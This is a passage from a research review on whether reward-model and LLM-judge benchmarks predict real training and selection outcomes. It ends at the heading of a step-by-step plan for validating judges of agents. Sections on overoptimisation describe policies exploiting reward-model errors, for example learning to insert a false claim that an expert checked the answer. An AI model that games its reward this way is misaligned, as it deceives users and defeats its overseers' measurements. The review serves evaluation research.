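| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |

With every base model, training on the Tulu data gives the higher factuality score, by 11 points on average, and training on the Skywork data gives the higher focus score, by 15 points on average. All these models output a single number and are tested on the same items in the same format, so the difference between judges and reward models can't explain the reversal. A simple trade-off between factuality and focus is also unlikely, because models trained on both collections keep most of each advantage.

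This is the strongest evidence that RewardBench 2 tests more than one ability, but it has two weaknesses. First, the five base models aren't independent. Four of them derive from the same original Llama model, and three of those four are successive training stages of the same Tulu model (the other is Llama 8B Instruct). Second, GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and was one of the two models that had to agree on each factuality label. Reward models trained on the Tulu data may therefore do well on factuality partly because they have learned GPT-4o's standards.

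The base model affects scores in other domains. With both collections, the Qwen-based reward model scores higher than the one based on Llama 8B on mathematics (71.6% versus 61.7%) but lower on safety (79.8% versus 89.6%). Its mathematics score is slightly higher than that of a reward model based on Llama 70B (69.9%). Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's ordinary language models are also strong at mathematics. The safety gap between the Qwen and Llama 8B models is similar with each collection alone, but the mathematics gap shrinks to less than a point with the Tulu data, so it is less certain that their ranking reverses between the two domains.

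These reversals are compatible with the correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 that Malik and colleagues found between whole benchmarks. A total score averages over the domains, so a gain on focus can cancel a loss on factuality.

The ranking of judges can also change from one task to another when they use the same format. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small judges with human raters. Llama-3-8B's ratings correlate with the human ratings at 0.46 for instruction following and 0.03 for mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B's at 0.15 and 0.51. The pattern fits Qwen's strength in mathematics, but one pair of judges is limited evidence.

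### Looking inside reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test what information a reward model contains rather than which response it prefers. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks, one each for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they freeze the reward model and take the internal representation from which it computes its score. They then train a small classifier to predict a human label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from that representation. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per task and a hard version with three.

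Wang and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six tasks. They suggest that training data concentrates on some qualities and that current training methods do not balance several well at once.

The scores are weaker evidence for six separate traits than they appear to be. Five of the 11 existing reward models in the table score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Classifiers that had learned nothing useful and always gave the most common label could produce such repeated scores. RM-Gemma-2B seems strong in one ability and weak in another, since it ties for the best correctness score on the easy version (74.5%) and for the worst harmlessness score (54.5%). But its correctness score drops to 27.2% on the hard version, which is below the one-third expected from random guessing among three labels.

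Even a good classifier would show only that the information is present in the model. A reward model could represent how long-winded a response is but give it no weight in its score. MRMBench therefore measures something different from benchmarks that compare scores.

Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used them to train language models. For each of the six qualities, the reward model's score on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the language model's results. But more training data may have raised all six scores together, so these correlations don't show that the qualities are separate.

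### Whether judges keep criteria apart

Many benchmarks ask judges to rate a response on several criteria. If the judges can't distinguish the criteria, the separate ratings contain little more information than one overall rating.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena. The judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so a response that a judge rated highly for style was usually rated highly for correctness too.

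Better language models may well write responses that are more correct, more complete and better written, so high correlations don't prove that the judges confuse the criteria. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one quality at a time, as RM-Bench does with style. Feuer and colleagues checked whether the correlations came from asking for all the ratings at once. When judges rated each criterion separately, the scores changed a good deal but the ranking of the language models did not.

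The judges' ratings on the five criteria also often explained little of their overall verdicts. The ratings left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. The study covers one benchmark and four older judges, so newer judges may do better. It still shows that listing five criteria in a prompt is no evidence that a judge measures five things.

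### Whether humans and judges find the same items hard

Even if judges and people agree on which responses are good, they could struggle with different cases. A benchmark might then be hard for the people who label it but easy for the judges it tests, or the reverse.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 language models with up to 14 billion parameters rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted the same statistical model to the human and AI ratings separately:

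log(P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)) = quality of summary − severity of rater − severity of criterion − threshold for c

This model predicts a rating for each rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues define residual hardness as the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. If the model predicts a 4 for two raters and they give 2 and 5, the distances are 2 and 1, and the residual hardness is 1.5.

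Human and AI estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. Between the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but still only 0.09 for hardness. Weak judges and careless human raters therefore don't seem to fully explain the mismatch in hardness.

Cong and colleagues caution that residual hardness reflects disagreement between raters and anything the statistical model leaves out, as well as item difficulty. An average over three or eight people is also noisy, which would lower the correlation even if humans and AI judges found the same cases hard.

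The differences between criteria are harder to explain as noise. If a case counts as hard when its residual hardness is above the group's median, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the AI judges and 51% were hard for the humans. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Consistency is about whether a summary agrees with the article's facts, so these AI judges seem to have more trouble than people with checking facts and less with judging how well the parts of a text fit together. Benchmarks that combine the two criteria in different proportions could therefore lead to different conclusions about how AI judges compare with people.

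### Which tests look different

The evidence for separate abilities is stronger for some tests than for others:

| Tests compared | Do they measure different abilities? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality and focus in RewardBench 2 | Probably | Changing the training data reverses the order, with the format held fixed |
| Mathematics and safety in RewardBench 2 | Perhaps | Changing the base model reverses the order, but the mathematics gap varies |
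| The two RewardBench versions against PPE Preference and RMB | Undecided | The scores differ by more than noise, but so do the topics, labels and response styles |
| PPE Correctness and PPE Preference | Partly, or the method differs | Noise alone cannot explain the gap |
| JudgeBench and PPE Correctness | Undecided | JudgeBench is too noisy for reward models |
| JudgeBench and MT-Bench, for judges | Undecided | MT-Bench scores are too close together |
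| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | No clear sign | Reward models rank almost the same on both |

The two parts of PPE correlate at 0.58 across the 24 earlier reward models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.80. Correcting for noise, with reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, raises the estimate to 0.62 and the top of the interval to 0.86. The two parts are therefore unlikely to measure exactly the same thing, though the interval is calculated as if related models were independent. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness also correlate at 0.58, but if JudgeBench's reliability is 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.80, and the two benchmarks could measure mostly the same ability.

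Starling-RM-34B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B rank in opposite orders on RewardBench and RMB, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this reversal to show that they measure different abilities.

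## Whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use

Even if every benchmark ranked reward models in the same order, the benchmarks could share an error, such as a preference for tidy formatting. To find such an error, researchers have to compare the scores with an outcome outside the benchmarks. Psychologists use the term "criterion validity" for how well a test predicts such an outcome.

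Researchers can judge a reward model in use by the quality of the responses it picks in best-of-N selection or by the quality of the language model that developers train with it. Training takes much more compute to study than selection, and the studies that include training are few and small.

### Picking the best of several responses

In the largest selection study, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. They then scored the response that each reward model rated highest. Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average scores on these tasks. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics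 and coding especially well.

Two features of the study helped make the correlation high. First, the 16 responses came from a weaker language model. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, so many of the responses were correct that the choice between them mattered little. Second, the reward models varied widely in quality. Across the 17 for which the paper lists both scores, the correlation is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three that score lowest on RewardBench 2. (All correlations from that list were calculated for this report.) The benchmark is still useful among decent reward models, but less useful than one would expect from a correlation of 0.87.

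Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for judges of instruction following in *IF-RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 842 instructions, each with several responses that human annotators checked against a list of constraints. Judges have to rank the responses, not just pick the best one. To see whether benchmark scores predict performance in use, they took 300 new instructions from a chat platform and collected eight responses to each. Fifteen judges and reward models each picked one response per instruction, and the outcome was the share of constraints that the picked response met.

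The paper gives the scores of all 15 on four benchmarks, from which these rank correlations follow:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-eight results |
|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.95 |
| LLMBar, adversarial items | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.80 |
| IFBench, with labels from GPT-4o | 0.74 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the difference. It ranks fourth of the 15 on the RewardBench 2 section, but seventh on IF-RewardBench and eighth in actual selection.

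With 15 models, the approximate 95% confidence intervals run from 0.85 to 0.98 for IF-RewardBench and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the RewardBench 2 section, so IF-RewardBench's advantage is not certain. The test also closely resembles IF-RewardBench. In both, the same 16 language models wrote the responses, and the same kind of annotators checked them against the same kind of list. The practical differences between judges were modest, as the best judge's picks met 85.7% of the constraints and the worst judge's met 79.6%.

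*Personalized RewardBench* also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. In both cases, the developers of the benchmark that did best chose the outcomes used for the comparison, so a comparison by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Researchers call the language model under training the policy. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The reward models fall into four groups:

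| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base model, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu base model, deliberately bad training data | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct base model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base model, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

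Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.72 with the results after PPO. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is −0.72.

The correlation of 0.72 depends heavily on one reward model and falls to 0.21 without it. That model scores 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the roughly 25 expected from guessing, so it has learned to prefer bad responses. PPO with this model lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Detecting such a model is useful, but few developers would consider using one.

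The negative figure comes from a difference between groups of reward models. The five models in the last two rows average 69.4 on RewardBench 2, nine points above the average for the nine models in the first row, but the policies trained with them average 3.6 points lower than those trained with the first-row models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1.

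Within the first group, the correlation is −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.49. The nine results differ by at most 1.2 points, so there was little variation for any benchmark to predict. Malik and colleagues conclude that a low score is a sign of a bad reward model, but that decent reward models on a matching base model all train the policy about equally well. The −0.72 therefore doesn't mean that raising a reward model's benchmark score makes it train policies worse. A study with fewer mismatched models would have produced a different figure.

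Other benchmarks did no better, although their scores for these 17 models agree closely with those of RewardBench 2:

| Benchmark | PPO result, all 17 | PPO result, without the three bad models | Best-of-16 result, without the three bad models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | 0.81 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 | 0.85 |
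| PPE Preference | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.88 |

The three identical figures of −0.72 are a coincidence. Because the five benchmarks agreed, a developer who checked them all before choosing a reward model for PPO would have been more confident in the choice but not much more likely to choose well.

The mismatch in base models was small, since Llama 8B Instruct and the Tulu models are close relatives. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into the same word pieces as the policy, because other combinations are hard to implement, so their results don't show how a reward model based on Gemma or Qwen would have performed. Weakening the penalty for departing from the starting policy did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

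### A test with human voters

Frick and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind for PPE in September 2024, with human votes as the outcome. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the "chosen" response in a training pair, and another of the 16 became the "rejected" one. The researchers then used DPO to train nine copies of the Llama model, each on the pairs from a different reward model.

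They put the copies on Chatbot Arena without revealing which was which, along with some untrained models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only differences between them matter:

| Reward model used for training | Mean accuracy on PPE Correctness | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
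| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 |
| No training | not applicable | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The best reward model raised the score by 38 Elo points, which means the model trained with it would win about 55% of votes against the untrained model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so those four can't be reliably ranked against each other.

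Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Accuracy on correctness predicted them less well. The means in the table correlate with the Arena scores at 0.60, and accuracy on mathematics alone at 0.75. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no relation to the Arena scores. A reward model can rank language models correctly when its scores are averaged over thousands of responses, but in training it has to choose between individual responses.

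They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. One reason may be that all nine reward models scored near the top of RewardBench, where the remaining differences may have reflected tuning to the benchmark more than quality. The correlation in the table of PPO results is also negative (−0.81), but it comes from mismatched base models and training data. Neither study gives reason to expect that, among strong models, a higher RewardBench score will lead to better training.

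The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence for PPE than it appears. It is based on only nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and topics, so the highest correlation is likely to be an overestimate. The outcome and PPE Preference both consist of votes on Chatbot Arena, so voters' preferences about style would affect both. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly and those with correctness did not change. Frick and three of his co-authors had also worked on the Athene project, whose reward models came first and second, although the voters could not have known this.

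### The same accuracy, different results

Human votes and task scores are noisy, and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this problem by treating one reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

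For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

share kept = (quality after training on the copy − starting quality) / (quality after training on the true standard − starting quality)

If quality starts at 2 and rises to 6 after training on the true standard, but only to 5 after training on the copy, the share of the gain kept is 3/4.

The copies' accuracy on RewardBench items correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The setting favoured accuracy as a predictor because the reward models, unlike those from different teams, had the same base model and differed mainly in random label errors.

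Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts in best-of-N selection, but at only 0.15 in PPO. They suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO, since every update changes the whole policy. In best-of-N selection, a reward model's mistakes on one prompt cannot affect results on another.

The quality of the responses in the test also affected how well it predicted performance. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a top response and a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards better responses, which the reward model then has to compare. Including more responses per prompt also improved prediction, even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

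### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write.

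The key quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score on that prompt. An example with two reward models shows why it matters. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each 25% of the time. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, and its probability is exp(number) divided by the sum for all responses. A training step changes each number by

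step size × probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

Reward model A orders the four responses perfectly but scores them almost alike. Reward model B recognises the best response and gets the order of the other three backwards, so it is right on only three of the six possible pairs. Both use the full scale from −1 to 1 on other responses, which this policy almost never writes. With a step size of 1, one step gives:

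| Response | Score from A | Score from B | Probability after a step with A | Probability after a step with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.53 | 1.0 | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.0 | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.1 | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.2 | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Model A has 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.000125. Model B has 50% accuracy and a variance of 0.157, and it pushes towards the best response 45 times as strongly. In best-of-N selection, A would be better. Both models pick the best response if it is in the sample, but when it is missing, A picks the next best and B picks the worst. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

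In their general result, the minimum training time grows as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is ten times as long, and the actual time can be longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but it would also amplify the noise in training, and it did not change the pattern in their preliminary experiments.

One experiment compared six reward models by using each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. One of the six was an artificial version of ArmoRM that ranked responses in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together, so it had perfect accuracy but a score variance of only 0.111. The other five ranked Pythia's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630.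 The perfectly accurate model increased true quality more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training data, the increase in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations cover six reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is in real reward models. Accuracy also mattered more later in training. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance. The scores it gave rose the most during training, without a matching rise in true quality.

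Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but similar scores to another's. In the second experiment, the best reward model differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models could be right for all of them. Low variance might also help explain why the Tulu policy did badly when trained with the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues did not measure the variance.

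Some mistakes in how a reward model ranks responses can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose it writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 40% and a bad one 59%, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.25. If the push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, the push is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response 0, training would make only the excellent response more common. A benchmark would still count the failure to rank mediocre above bad as an error.

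Shang and colleagues therefore developed versions of accuracy that weight each error by how much it would harm training. Across several datasets and families of language models, these usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations could still be weak.

### When training exploits the errors

Selecting responses by a reward model's scores, or training a model on those scores, favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

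In its mildest form, this problem requires only random error. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Such a reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. The top score among 16 responses averages about 2.5, but the true quality of that response averages only 1.25, because the other half of its score comes from error. Choosing from more responses still improves quality in this case, but by half as much as the scores suggest. When large overestimates are more common than under a bell curve, quality can fall as the number of responses grows, as it did for many reward models on the coding problems in PPE.

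Training makes rare flaws much more serious. In the standard form of RLHF, the training objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a false claim that an expert has checked the answer, and the reward model scores such responses 2 points too high. If all other scores are equal and λ is 0.2, the exponential factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the share of responses with the false claim rises from 0.1% to 96%. With a λ of 1, it rises only to 0.7%.

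This flaw would barely lower a benchmark score. If the benchmark's responses contained the false claim as rarely as the starting policy's do, only about 0.2% of pairs would be affected, and getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The flaw would also have little effect on best-of-16 selection, since only 1.6% of sets of 16 responses would include one with the false claim. A high score on fixed responses can therefore be a fair guide to selection but a poor guide to training, because training changes the responses that the reward model has to judge.

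Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very rare responses have a negligible effect, but their guarantee covers only a limited training time. The required rarity grows exponentially with training time, so their result doesn't contradict this example.

The outcome studies mostly avoided the conditions where overoptimisation is worst. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy, so their results would not show a collapse late in training. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of responses, so the policies did not generate new responses to be scored during training. They warn that PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation.

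*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges with almost the same benchmark accuracy had very different effects when used for training. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B correctly judged 74.1% and 74.7% of pairs on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE Preference. The paper then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The judges' rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. The other policy's average score on those tests collapsed.

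Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. For example, it might choose the kinder reply to an upset user because that reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

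The explanation is plausible, but comparing two judges can't establish it because they also differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the figures partly reflect its standards. A judge's stated reason may also not be what determined its verdict. These problems don't affect the difference between the two policies, which none of the three accuracy scores predicted.

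## How to validate a benchmark suite for models that oversee other models

Many language models work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by clicking, searching or running code. Researchers call the record of those steps a trajectory. Judge models read trajectories to decide whether an agent did its job, and their mistakes affect both the rankings of agents and the training of new ones. Validating a benchmark suite for these judges takes about eight steps. For example, suppose a company is building a suite to test judges of agents that run errands on the web, such as booking a table.

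### Step 1: State the construct and the use

The company wants a judge to keep the best of eight attempts at each task, and it also wants to know which agents work carelessly. These uses require measuring different constructs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates outcome (whether a reasonable user would consider the task done) from process (how well the agent handled what it could control). An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because of a login wall gets full credit for process and fails on outcome.

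The definitions also have to settle disputed cases. Rosset and colleagues count it as a success if an agent books the right table through a different website from the one the user named, because they assume the user mainly wants the table. They count it as a failure if the agent also buys a warranty the user didn't request.

The scoring rule also depends on how the judge will be used. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 model judges grade 1,994 answers. The grades of 36 judges correlated at 0.80 or more with the human consensus, but only 27 of those judges also agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. A judge that grades everything slightly too harshly can still pick the best of eight attempts but would be a poor choice for pass-or-fail decisions.

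### Step 2: Cross traits with methods

The company tests outcome and process in two ways each, using different formats and different sources of labels. In the first, a judge passes or fails a single trajectory, and the company compares the verdict with labels from human annotators. In the second, a judge picks the better of two attempts at the same task. For outcome pairs, a program checks which attempt left the website in the requested state. For process pairs, researchers insert a mistake into a copy of a sound trajectory.

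A judge's results also depend on the information it receives. *EVIDENT* (2026) compares two inputs for the same judge and the same trajectories of agents that operate graphical interfaces. Agreement with human labels was 89% to 97% when the judge received evidence extracted from the screenshots, but 58% to 72% when it received the raw images. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at checking long solutions rose from 40.2% to 79.8% when it also had reference material. The company therefore gives every judge the same input within each test.

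### Step 3: Choose judges from many families

Suppose the two outcome tests truly correlate at 0.8, and the company wants to rule out a correlation of only 0.5. Sampling error depends on the size of the correlation, so statisticians first convert correlations with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This turns 0.8 into 1.099 and 0.5 into 0.549. On the new scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the difference must be 2.80 standard errors, so

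n = 3 + (2.80 / 0.549)² ≈ 29

Detecting smaller differences between correlations takes many more models, about 59 to tell 0.9 from 0.8 and about 150 to tell 0.8 from 0.7. Comparing two estimated correlations also takes more models, about 55 for each correlation if they come from separate sets.

Related models add less information than independent ones. A rough rule from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent models by dividing the number tested by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of models per family and ρ, from 0 to 1, is how similar results are within a family. With four judges per family and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the company needs about 73 judges to match 29 independent ones. It tests 76, from 19 families. Statisticians designed this rule for averages, so it is only a guide for correlations. Desai and colleagues handled the problem more directly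 by resampling whole families, not single models, to calculate their confidence intervals. Land and Bikel excluded near-duplicates, so the patterns of right and wrong answers for any two of their 114 models correlated below 0.8.

Using the same model with several prompts doesn't produce several independent judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested all 30 combinations of six judging methods and five language models on MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 trajectories of agents operating Android phones. The judging method explained 49% of the variance in accuracy and the language model 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the judging method explained 11% and the language model 49%.

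### Step 4: Estimate reliability

The company wants each of its four tests to have a reliability of 0.9. The MobileJudgeBench results give an idea of how many trajectories that takes. The 30 combinations average 84.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With 931 trajectories, a score has a standard error of 1.2 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 (calculated for this report). With the same spread of ability, a test would need about 780 trajectories for a reliability of 0.9 and about 350 for 0.8.

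These numbers are probably somewhat high. They imply a standard error of 1.7 points for the difference between two judges, but the intervals that Wang and colleagues report for two such differences imply about 0.9. Their standard error is smaller because all the judges see the same trajectories.

Researchers often check a judge on far fewer trajectories. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of 128 trajectories. The margin of error is about five points either way, which is small enough to show that one judge is broadly sound. But 128 trajectories would be too few to rank judges, since MobileJudgeBench scores based on that many would have a reliability of only about 0.60.

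### Step 5: Separate judging from general ability

Suppose the company's four tests correlate as follows:

| | Outcome, single | Process, single | Outcome, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, single | 0.60 | | |
| Outcome, pairs | 0.72 | 0.50 | |
| Process, pairs | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Tests of the same trait agree best, as Campbell and Fiske's conditions require. But more capable models may simply do better at everything. To check, the company looks up each judge's score on a general capability index that includes no judging tasks. If the index correlates at 0.65 with all four tests, the correlation that remains after removing its influence is

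(r − 0.65²) / (1 − 0.65²)

This gives 0.52 for the two outcome tests and 0.45 for the two process tests, but only 0.13 for an outcome test and a process test in different formats. General ability therefore explains most of the overlap between outcome and process. But the two tests of each trait also share something that general ability doesn't explain. If the first two figures had fallen close to zero, the suite would have added little to an ordinary capability ranking.

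*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.81 across 20 models between how well they judge single steps and how well they judge final outcomes. The benchmark has 1,000 trajectories from tool-using agents, with a human label on each of 8,509 steps. General ability may explain much of the correlation. The models also come from only six families, and eight of them are versions of Qwen3. By the rule in step 3, the 20 models count as about nine independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.96.

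### Step 6: Test against an outcome in use

For its first use, the company has an agent make eight attempts at each of 500 tasks. Each judge picks one attempt per task, and the company measures the success rate of each judge's picks. With 500 tasks, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points.

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on GAIA, a set of research questions for agents. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking labelled 60.2% of the GAIA steps correctly, against 73.8% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Yet the attempts chosen using DeepSeek's verdicts were right 64.2% of the time, against 58.5% for those chosen using Gemini's. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the difference is only three questions, which is too few to conclude that step accuracy is useless.

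If the company also plans to train agents on the verdicts, it needs some training runs, because training can exploit errors that rarely matter in selection. Wang and colleagues tested judges for both ranking and training agents. Accuracy on MobileJudgeBench was strongly associated with how well a judge ranked agents, but precision (the share of its "success" verdicts that are right) was not. In reinforcement learning, the more accurate the judge, the better the agent trained with it. Such a match is stronger evidence with more judges, since the order of three judges would match by chance one time in six.

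### Step 7: Audit the labels

Two annotators label each trajectory independently, and the company keeps a record of their disagreements. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, shows why that record is useful. Five annotators were unanimous on 68 of 100 trajectories, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on trajectories that one or two annotators had also flagged, so many of its apparent errors were on cases that also divided the annotators.

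Annotators who see an AI model's suggestion may follow it. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators suggested labels from three models, then had a separate group label 100 trajectories without suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps, while the original annotators agreed with each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. The suggestions' influence could still explain part of the five-point gap, because the original annotators had all seen the same ones.

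Once it has the judges' results, the company checks every item flagged by a statistical search for wrong labels, plus 300 random unflagged items. If none of the 300 labels is wrong, the error rate among unflagged items is probably below 1%.

### Step 8: Repeat as models change

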